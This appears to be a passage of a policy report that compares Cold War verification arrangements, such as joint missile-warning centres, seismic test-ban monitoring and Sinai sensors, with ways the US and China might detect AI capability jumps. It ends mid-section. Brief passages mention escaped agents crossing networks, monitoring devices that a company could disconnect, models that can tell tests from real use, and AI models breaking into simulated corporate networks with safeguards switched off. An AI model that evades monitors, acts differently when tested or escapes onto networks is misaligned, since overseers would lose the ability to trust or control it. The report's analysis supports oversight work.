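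The centre occupied a room on the second floor of an office building at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. It had desks with computers, a large video display and a red telephone with a secure line to Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Staff Missile Center*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* reports that 19 Russian officers were there over the New Year. Each shift had three Russian officers, three American officers and two American military translators, and the joint watch ran around the clock from 30 December.

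The crews watched only American warning data. The data came from satellites and long-range radars, and NORAD's computers at nearby Cheyenne Mountain processed them before the crews saw them. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said the Russians would not be able to manipulate the data, according to Nextgov's *U.S., Russia form Y2K nuke center* (1999). The Americans also promised information about other events that might cause alarm, such as airspace violations.

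If the screens showed a launch, the officers of both countries were to discuss it and report to Moscow by telephone. An American crew commander described the centre to the Los Angeles Times (2000) as a "fusion center between Moscow and Cheyenne Mountain". If Russia's own warning system broke down, officers in Russia could also call their colleagues in Colorado and ask what the American screens showed. They would probably find the answer easier to believe from a Russian officer they knew than from an American general. But the officer in Colorado could vouch only for what was on the screen, and could not know what NORAD had left out.

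The two governments set up the centre quickly. Hamre was already describing it in March 1999, and the Arms Control Association reported that it had completed its tests by late November. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had already agreed in September 1998 to share early-warning data. The Americans used their own base and data, so they did not have to build anything in Russia or connect two secret computer systems. The arrangement was temporary, and nobody could postpone the deadline. It went ahead despite the two governments' quarrel over Russia's war in Chechnya.

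There was no nuclear crisis at New Year, so the centre tested working routines but not the handling of a dangerous alarm. American officials found it useful because it let the two militaries try out hardware, procedures and ways of presenting the data before committing to a permanent centre.

### The design for Moscow

Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed on the Joint Data Exchange Center on 4 June 2000. The White House's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2000) puts the centre at 16 Tayninskaya Street and lists its planned staff. It would have an American head and a Russian head with equal rights. Each country would provide six crews of two officers, so four people would be on watch at any time. Including managers and technicians, there would be 16 Americans and 81 Russians, because Russia, as host, would also supply guards, electricians and cleaners.

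Both countries would supply data this time. For each ballistic missile launch that it detected, a government would report the following, as far as it knew them:

- the time and place of launch
- the general type of missile, such as intercontinental or short-range
- the direction of flight
- the area and time of impact
- whether there was one missile or several

Each government would share processed data without saying which satellite or radar had detected the launch, because the raw readings might have shown the other side what its sensors could detect and what they missed. An American official said in the White House's *Press Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Early Warning System Agreement* that the processed data would arrive within a minute. The two countries' data would appear on separate displays, side by side. This was less convenient than one merged picture, but everyone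 in the room would notice if one country's system showed five missiles and the other's showed none, an advantage the officials did not mention.

The governments planned to widen the exchange in three phases:

1. They would begin with their own intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles and, with rare exceptions, their own space rockets.
2. They would add their other ballistic missiles, if these had a range above 1,500 kilometres or climbed higher than 500.
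3. They would then add other countries' missiles that were heading over or towards American or Russian territory, some foreign space launches, and any foreign launch that the other side's warning system might misinterpret.

A companion agreement followed on 16 December 2000. Bleek, an arms control writer, reported that it required the United States and Russia to notify each other of planned missile and space launches. These notices, broader than those under the 1988 agreement, would go into a database at the Moscow centre. In a joint statement published by the US government's International Information Programs, the two countries promised to open the system to other countries later.

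American officials wanted the two agreements to work together, so that an officer who saw a launch on the screen could check whether it had been announced. This would have addressed the failure of 1995, when Norway's letter reached the foreign ministry but not the radar operators who detected the rocket. A shared AI centre might use the same arrangement. Officers who saw a sudden surge of activity from an AI company's network could check whether the company had announced a large test for that day.

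### Taxes, liability and lost urgency

The centre was due to begin work in the autumn of 2001, but the memorandum's negotiators had put off deciding whether Russia could tax equipment the Americans brought into the country and who would pay if the work caused damage. The memorandum also barred construction until an agreement on liability was in force, so a legal dispute could delay building indefinitely.

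Philip Jamison, a Pentagon official, told a seminar about a year after the signing that Russia insisted on the taxes and wanted the United States to accept liability for the construction, Fox News reported. He said testing could start at the end of 2002 if the governments settled both matters within two months, but they did not. In June 2008 American lawyers were in Moscow for another round of talks on liability. A leaked State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), still listed liability and taxation as impediments. Russia went to war with Georgia six weeks later, and the memorandum's initial ten-year term was due to end in June 2010. The delay also held up the new launch notices, which depended on the same centre.

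The dispute over customs duties probably lasted because neither government suffered any obvious harm while it continued. The Colorado centre had to be ready by New Year's Eve, but nothing in particular would happen if the Moscow centre opened years late. The duties alone are unlikely to have blocked a project that two presidents urgently wanted, since the money at stake was surely small compared with the damage an accidental war would do.

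The contrast suggests that a US-China AI centre would be easier to start as a temporary arrangement in an existing building, with one country's equipment. A permanent site would again raise the questions of tax and liability, along with a harder one about transferring technology. In 2000 the United States and Russia made any transfer of equipment to the Moscow centre subject to their export laws, and American law now restricts sales of advanced computer chips to China.

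### Whether filtered data would have helped

Reporters at the June 2000 briefing quickly found the plan's main weakness, which was that each government would decide what to put on its own display. One reporter asked about the Norwegian rocket, which Western governments had considered harmless and Russia had found ominous. Under the plan, the Americans would have had to report it only if they had guessed that it would worry the Russians. An official answered that the negotiators had tried to cover such a case, and that launches near Russia's borders would generally deserve a report. But he confirmed that the United States would not have to report, for example, an Israeli launch that was not heading for Russia.

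Another reporter asked why the two countries needed a centre when they could send each other the data. The official replied that officers who were unsure about something could turn to "people they know on a day to day basis". Those people would have secure lines to their own headquarters and could pass the question on, so the two sides might clear up a doubt within minutes. He expected most of the officers to be lieutenants and captains, with access to colonels and generals.

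This is a good answer for a case like 1995. A Russian officer who saw an unexplained rocket could have asked the American beside him, whose display might have shown a single launch from a Norwegian research range. The display left out the satellite's name, but that would not have mattered much. If the Americans had failed to foresee the Russians' concern, they would have learned of it from the officer's question.

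The 1983 alarm is a harder case. If the Soviet display had shown five American missiles and the American display had shown none, the American officer would have said that his country had launched nothing. He would have said the same during a real attack, and might even have believed it. The centre would have been useless against a deliberate attack, because the attacker would have kept its own display clear. The Soviet officers would still have had to rely on their own radar and on Petrov's kind of reasoning.

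Daily work together might have helped in a less direct way. Every missile test would have appeared on both displays, so the officers would have learned how closely the two systems usually agreed and what kinds of mistake each one made. An officer who had seen sunlight cause a false satellite warning would be quicker to suspect it the next time. This knowledge of the equipment can be useful even to people who don't trust each other. It is unknown whether such habits would have formed in Moscow, because the only joint crews worked together for a few weeks.

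Blair and his colleagues compared the performance of the American and Russian warning systems working separately and together. He told The Christian Science Monitor, in *US and Russia nukes*, that the combined system would perform 20 to 70 percent better, partly because Russian radars could detect launches from the Middle East. The agreement would have achieved only part of this gain, because it let each side withhold data on many launches by other countries.

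## Sensors both sides could trust: nuclear tests and the Sinai

In the planned Moscow centre, each government would have chosen what the other saw. The treaty that bans nuclear tests shares data more openly. Instruments around the world send the same readings to every country that has signed, including the United States, Russia and China. No government can edit the readings before the others see them, though governments can still disagree about what they mean. American and Soviet scientists took an early step towards this kind of sharing in Kazakhstan in 1986.

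### American instruments in Kazakhstan

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined, but the Reagan administration declined. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. A leading Soviet scientist said Moscow had approved the project to convince sceptics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists to Monitor Near Soviet A-Site* (1986).

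By autumn the Americans were running seismometers at three places around the test site near Semipalatinsk. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes plans to put better instruments in boreholes 300 feet deep, where they could detect explosions as small as a few tons at the test site. American and Soviet scientists staffed the stations together. In September 1987 they set off three large chemical explosions to see how well the stations recorded them.

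The American half of the exchange was harder. The US government would not let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites in Nevada unless they also watched a nuclear test and a demonstration of the American method for measuring one. NRDC planned to build the stations without the visit.

NRDC was campaigning for a test ban, and no government had to accept its data. But the project showed that Moscow would let foreigners put sensitive instruments next to one of its most secret sites, which many in Washington had doubted.

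### Measuring each other's explosions

The two governments were meanwhile arguing about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations all over the world can detect an explosion of that size, but the governments disagreed about how accurately the stations could measure it.

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion, its yield, in two steps. They first measure the P waves, which travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air, and calculate a magnitude:

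M = log(A/T) + C

A is the height of the largest wave, T is the time that one wave cycle takes, and C corrects for distance. They then work out the yield q from a formula fitted to earlier explosions of known size:

M = a + b log q + bias

The bias term corrects for the rock under the test site. The United States had fitted its formula mostly to tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. The rock under Semipalatinsk weakens them less, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an equal one in Nevada. When American seismologists applied the same formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

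*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that in 1977 an Air Force scientific panel accepted that Soviet readings needed a correction. The panel recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it did not want to underestimate any Soviet test. The US government then accused Moscow of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. After correction with the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but random error would explain the excess.

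The size of that random error was also in dispute. Officials usually described seismic estimates as accurate within a factor of two, which means that 95% of the measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Seismologists could do better by combining different kinds of waves. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√Z)

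Three methods with a factor of two would therefore give a combined factor of about 1.5.

An imprecise instrument can still deter cheating. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below. A government that wanted to cheat also could not know which way the error would go, since a 200-kiloton test might be measured at 250.

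*Test ban compliance*, an article in Science, argued, however, that distant seismic stations did not measure yields accurately enough for effective verification. The Reagan administration wanted to use CORRTEX, which estimates yield from how fast the shock wave crushes and shortens a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. It expected CORRTEX to be accurate within a factor of 1.3. But an error of one metre in the distance could change an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50 kilotons. The method is also useless against secret tests, because the host must announce the explosion and let foreigners install the cable.

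In 1988 the two governments agreed to test their methods on each other's explosions. Soviet scientists went to Nevada for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk for one on 14 September. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, both sides measured the yield on site each time. The Semipalatinsk measurement let seismologists compare a measured yield with the seismic waves from that site, so they relied less on a formula based on Nevada tests. This narrowed the dispute about the bias, although one explosion could not remove the random error.

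In the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, using the method Washington had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials insisted that the test was within the limit, and they were probably right. The treaty's negotiators had expected such problems and allowed each side one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

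The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine think that measurement was never the main obstacle and that the US government used it to put off a complete test ban. Paine worked for NRDC, so he was not neutral, but their explanation fits the fact that the government kept making its accusations after several reviews had found no technical basis for them. Better instruments can settle a technical dispute, but they help much less when a government has other reasons to prolong it.

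The experiment was also the first chance for scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories to work together. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought these personal contacts mattered more than the measuring procedures.

### How a reading reaches every capital

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, runs the International Monitoring System. Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* describes a complete network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. The CTBTO (2026) reports that it had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February 2026.

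| Type of station | Planned number | What it records |
|---|---:|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in the ground, sent to Vienna continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Waves in the ground, sent when Vienna asks for them |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles and, at half of the stations, radioactive gases |

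Seismic stations can locate an underground explosion within hours, but a large chemical explosion produces similar waves. Radioactive xenon leaking from the ground can show that the explosion was nuclear, although the gas may take days or weeks to drift to a station and sometimes never reaches one.

Most stations belong to the country they stand in, and its own technicians look after them. Other governments therefore need some assurance that the technicians have not changed the data. A seismic reading travels as follows:

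1. The instrument records the movement of the ground. It sits in a closed vault or borehole, with equipment that reports if anyone opens it.
2. A device at the station attaches a digital signature, which it calculates from the reading and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has altered the reading.
3. The station sends the signed reading to the International Data Centre in Vienna, often by satellite.
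4. Computers in Vienna compare the times at which waves reached different stations and calculate where and when the event happened. They produce a first list of events within hours, and analysts then correct it.
5. The centre makes the raw readings and the lists available to every country that has signed the treaty.
6. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

Signing a station's data suits this task better than encrypting it. If the data were encrypted, the host might suspect that the station was also sending something else. With signed data, the host can read everything that leaves its territory but cannot change it without detection. This authentication proves only that the data come from the instrument. It cannot show whether a technician disturbed the ground nearby, for example, although data from neighbouring stations might reveal the discrepancy.

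The data centre can filter out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves the final judgement to governments. That makes it easier for rivals to host stations, since no international official can declare them guilty. It also means that disagreements over a reading may go unresolved.

Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the network can detect an explosion of 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world. Its designers had aimed for 1,000 tonnes. Floyd expects further improvement but said the network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, which the treaty also bans.

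For these, the treaty provides for consultations and, as a last resort, on-site inspections. Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) describes 250 experts practising such an inspection in the desert that month. They cannot yet carry out a real one because the treaty is not in force. Nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so, including the United States and China.

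### North Korea, Nyonoksa and Lop Nur

North Korea has tested nuclear weapons six times, from 2006 to 2017, and the network detected every test. The first was small, probably below one kiloton, but stations on several continents recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in Canada detected radioactive xenon that could have drifted from North Korea. The stations detected no such gas after the second test, in 2009, so there was strong evidence of an explosion but no direct proof that it was nuclear. North Korea announced its tests, which made it easier to judge whether they were nuclear.

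In January 2016 North Korea claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb. Seismic readings could not establish what kind of bomb it was. They pointed to a yield far too small for a successful full-sized hydrogen bomb, but could not rule out a failed test or a smaller device that used some of the same technology. Even so, the United States, China and Russia could all look at the same magnitude and location, so none of them had to rely on another's intelligence service to know that North Korea had set off a bomb.

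In August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five nuclear specialists. Three seismic stations and one infrasound station recorded it. American officials suspected an accident with a nuclear-powered missile, and radioactive particles might have shown what kind of reactor was involved. Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data within two days of the explosion, and two more, at Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped soon afterwards.

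The operators reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary, which was plausible because the treaty was not in force. Some stations later came back and supplied missing data. The network had shown when and roughly where something exploded, but it could not establish the cause or whether Russia had switched the stations off on purpose. Signatures protect data against changes but cannot make a country send them. Everyone can at least see a gap in the data, and four stations failing within days of a nuclear accident looked suspicious.

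Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023 but has not left the system. Floyd told Kommersant that all 32 Russian facilities are complete and that Russia keeps them running and sends their data to Vienna.

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna replied that it had found no event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, points out that this left three possibilities: the explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre had missed it, or there had been no explosion.

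On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The station belongs to the international network, as the Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports, so China and every other signatory could get the same data. The CTBTO then confirmed that the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart. They were far below its 500-tonne threshold, and the CTBTO could not determine their cause from these data alone.

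An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so it tends to produce strong P waves. The slipping rock in an earthquake produces more shear waves, which move the ground sideways. The Norwegian monitoring foundation NORSAR found relatively strong P waves in this signal. But small earthquakes can look similar, especially when only one station has recorded them well. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the American claim, according to Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite pictures either.

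The signal was much weaker than those from earlier Chinese tests. Dengler (2026), in *Not My Fault*, puts the tests at Lop Nur from 1990 to 1996 at magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5. The signal was 2.15 magnitude units below even the weakest of those tests, which means its waves were about 140 times smaller.

The yield is just as uncertain. NORSAR's Ben Dando told NPR, in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that an ordinary nuclear explosion of this magnitude would equal perhaps tens of tons of TNT. DiNanno claimed that China had muffled its tests by setting them off in large underground cavities, a method called decoupling. Liang cites an estimate by the American National Academies that decoupling in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. An explosion that appeared to be 20 tons could then have been 400 to 800 tons.

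China calls the accusation groundless and says the United States wants an excuse to resume its own tests. Yeaw would not tell NPR whether the United States had secret evidence beyond the seismic data. The public evidence is too weak to support his confidence, but it does not clear China.

An older case shows that such doubts can sometimes be settled. On 1 August 1986, during the Soviet testing halt, a tremor occurred near the Soviet test site on Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. Regional readings could not explain it, but Smith reports in *Geosciences* that data from more distant stations later showed it was an earthquake. The 2020 event may have been too weak for distant stations to help. An inspection might have done more to settle the question, since radioactive gas can seep from the ground for some time after a test.

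The two countries could calibrate their instruments together, as was done in 1988, but they are working separately. *US says it conducted experiment* (Singh, 2026) reports that the United States set off chemical explosives underground in September 2026 to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests. Scientific contact has also become riskier. A US senator says China has wrongfully held Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, since November 2024, according to *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months* (Valerio and McCarthy, 2026). His supporters say he faces spying charges. No public evidence connects his detention with the alleged test.

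### American sensors in the Sinai

In the 1970s, Egypt and Israel instead had a third country operate the sensors and report the readings. They had fought in the Sinai in 1973, and in September 1975 they signed an agreement that moved Israeli forces east of the Mitla and Giddi passes, the main routes through the mountains of western Sinai. Each side feared that the other would use the passes for a surprise attack.

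The agreement allowed Egypt and Israel one surveillance station each near the passes. American civilians supervised access to both stations and checked that each government used its station only for surveillance. They also ran three watch stations of their own and fields of unattended sensors along the approaches, which detected the vibration, sound or heat of people and vehicles. When a sensor gave an alarm, an American could look through binoculars or a camera to see whether the cause was a tank, a UN truck or a camel.

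The operators had to tell Egypt, Israel and the UN at once about any movement of armed forces other than UN troops into the passes, and about any preparations they saw for such a movement. Neither government had reason to suspect that the other was getting a fuller report through the official channel. The Americans worked there from February 1976 until early 1980, after Egypt and Israel had made peace. Neither army tried to seize the passes in that time.

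The sensors were only partly responsible for this. UN soldiers stood between the armies, both governments wanted the agreement to last, and a column of tanks was hard to hide in the desert. The United States was Israel's main weapons supplier and therefore not neutral, but Egypt wanted better relations with Washington and Israel depended on American support, so each had reason to avoid being caught by US observers.

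### What an AI monitor could borrow

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground even if the government responsible wants to hide it, but a capability jump has no known signature that a distant instrument could reliably record. Even an electricity meter at the data centre would not help much, because a failed training run may use as much power as a successful one.

Compute, the processing power used to train a model, is an unreliable guide to capability, although models trained with more of it are often better. Estimating capability from compute would repeat the mistake of applying Nevada's formula to Kazakhstan, because a company with better methods can get more capability from the same compute. An outsider who did not know about those methods would underestimate the result. Seismologists could correct their formula with an explosion of known yield, but AI capability has no agreed unit like the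 kiloton, so governments would first have to agree on which tests to use.

The United States and China could still borrow joint calibration. American and Chinese testers could each run the same evaluation on a model that is already public, compare their scores and work out why they differ. Neither government would reveal a secret model. From any difference in scores, the testers would learn how much error to allow before relying on the test for a warning. The "one or two slight breaches" rule of 1974 suggests that the two sides should agree on this allowance before a disputed result appears.

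Digital signatures would carry over more easily. A device in a data centre could sign its records of chip use or of an AI agent's actions, and both governments could check that nobody had changed them afterwards. They would still need to know whether the device covered all the relevant chips, and the company or its government could disconnect it. When the Russian stations stopped sending data after Nyonoksa, other stations could still supply some evidence, but the only sensors monitoring a secret training run might all be in the same building.

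Unintended model behaviour is closer to the Sinai case, because an escaped agent that enters a foreign network has to cross a boundary where someone can put a sensor. An outside operator could report unusual traffic to both governments at the same time, as the Americans did in the Sinai passes. It is hard to think of a country that could do this for the United States and China, since none has as much influence over them as Washington had over Egypt and Israel. Computer networks also have far more ways through than the mountains of western Sinai, where the Americans could concentrate on two passes.

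## Detecting a capability jump: the models of 2026 as a test

A government that wants to know whether a rival's AI has jumped ahead can estimate the rival's computing power, test any models it can get and watch what people do with them. In 2026 these methods would have given little notice of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders got their first detailed evidence about both models from the developers' announcements. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it started using the model internally, and OpenAI spoke publicly about Astra within days of the tests that worried it. Even then, people who looked at different tests could reasonably disagree about whether Astra was a jump.

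### Chips, power and satellite pictures

Satellites can photograph the construction of a large AI data centre, its electrical substations and its rows of cooling units, while trade records and company accounts give some idea of how many chips went in. The power supply also allows a rough estimate. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site then holds about 70,000 chips, and the compute C that it could put into training a model is

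C = N × S × U × T

N is the number of chips, S is the number of operations each can do per second, U is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and T is the time in seconds. If each chip can do 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed for 90 days, C is about 2 × 10^26 operations.

An outside analyst has to guess most of these numbers. Over those 90 days, the chips might have been training one model, running hundreds of small experiments or answering customers' questions. But pictures of construction sites can still show months in advance that a rival will have much more computing power.

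### Why compute alone misleads

Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. GPT-5 was nevertheless more capable. A government that tracked only compute would have expected it to be less capable. No training-compute estimate is public for Mythos Preview, Astra or any other closed frontier model of 2026, so that government would have had no compute figure for these models.

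OpenAI has since published figures that help to explain the discrepancy. Developers first train a model to predict the next fragment of text, which they call pretraining, and then train it further on tasks such as coding and mathematics. They can measure the result of pretraining on text that the model has not met before:

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first fragment, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second, and so on through all n fragments. A lower L means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use this measure to compare their models and to set shared safety standards.

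The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4 on perplexity, although almost three years separated them. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later training. Perplexity then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A rival with access to these figures would therefore have missed most of one period of rapid progress and noticed the next. The figures are also hard to compare between companies, because each company splits text into fragments differently.

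Anthropic's recent progress would have been just as hard to infer from its chips. METR examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused this. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but warned that this number was very uncertain.

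### How the main tests work

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays human experts to do a set of computer tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the probability p that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human t hours:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

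The time horizon h is the task length t at which the model has an even chance of success, and b determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The 2025 paper found that h had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later measurements gave a doubling time of about four months.

METR can estimate a model's time horizon, h, only if the model fails enough of the long tasks. When it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By then a rival could have learned from the chart that the model was very good, but not how much better it was than its predecessors. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks and that METR skips some models.

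In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Some of the models' results improved exponentially, but the models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

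The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and tests on one scale. It assumes that a model with capability C will score

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a test of difficulty D, where a describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit a large collection of scores. The formula also gives a sense of how much a near-maximum score can hide. If a(C − D) rises from 0 to 1, the expected score goes from 50% to 73%. If it rises from 4 to 5, the score only goes from 98% to 99%, although the model has improved by the same amount.

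AISI measures models' hacking ability with short exercises on single skills and with ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model was also the first to finish a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

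AISI also counted the steps each model completed in that attack. Mythos Preview averaged 22, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The improvement looks like a jump when measured by completed attacks, which rose from none to three in ten, but more like steady progress when measured by steps, and both descriptions are correct. About a month afterwards, AISI tested the later version of Mythos Preview, which finished this attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

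ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns in unfamiliar puzzle environments. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, compares how many actions models and humans need. The test usefully supplements the others because it does not depend on professional knowledge, though a government worried about cyberattacks would learn little from it directly.

### Was Astra a jump?

The first step is to work out where the trend would have put the new model. Epoch AI's index stood at 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and at 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, a rise of 17 points in about 13 months. Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since late 2024 is 14 points a year. The expected rise was therefore

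14 × 13/12 ≈ 15 points

Astra scored about two points higher on the index, which is less than two months of ordinary progress and could easily be measurement error. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Two governments that relied on the index alone would have had no reason to exchange a warning about Astra.

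Other measures would have led them to a different conclusion:

| Measure | Earlier result | GPT-6 Astra | Was it a jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 | Hardly: about 2 points above trend |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (best model in March 2026) | 62.7% | A huge rise, but there was no earlier trend |
| ExploitBench (writing attacks on known flaws) | 78.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100% | Unclear, since 100% is the maximum |
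| Zero Energy (AISI's hardest range) | No successes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Success in every completed run | Yes, compared with AISI's forecast |

The index combines many skills, so a large gain in one can leave the average almost unchanged. A rival government would probably care more about hacking, where Astra stood out, than about the average. But if the measure is chosen after the results are known, it is too easy to pick whichever one moved most. If both sides follow a dozen tests, at least one test will often show a dramatic change.

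New tests have no earlier trend to compare results with. ARC-AGI-3, for example, came out in March 2026, and scores on it rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months. AISI partly got round this problem with Zero Energy by making a forecast. It had expected that no model released in 2026 would break into the simulated network, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said afterwards that he had thought it would hold "for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two governments could do the same, since writing down a forecast beforehand makes it much harder to argue later about whether a result was surprising.

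Anthropic tried to measure the jump at Mythos Preview by fitting a bent line to its own version of the index, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and dividing the slope after the bend by the slope before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three earlier models it used as the turning point. A treaty that required a warning when the rate of progress doubled would have required one for some of these choices but not others. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says the error bars are large because few available tests are hard enough for the model. It also repeated the analysis for earlier release dates, using only the data available at the time, to check whether every new model had looked like a jump when it came out. Any shared alarm would need the same check for false positives.

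### The set-up can change the answer

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard software. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 99.9% with another set-up. The software around a model manages such things as what it remembers from earlier moves. OpenAI's rivals did not have access to the set-up behind the higher score, so the lower one is fairer for comparing models. But a rival government would want to know what OpenAI can do with Astra, and the higher score may be closer to that.

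A perfect score can also mislead. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the ExploitBench problems in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws first made public between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that the model still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. The old test exaggerated Astra's absolute ability and hid the size of its lead over its predecessor.

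The Zero Energy result is stronger evidence, because AISI did not plant a way in. The model started without login details and had to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, from the research part of a fictional company's network. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the original Astra.

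The simulated company had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections and the models' own safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions are good reasons not to conclude that Astra could break into any real company. They matter less for judging whether there was a jump, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and failed every time. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since more money or better software might improve them.

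Models that can tell a test from real use make any single result less trustworthy still.

### When outsiders found out

The public record allows a rough comparison of how long each model's abilities stayed inside the company.

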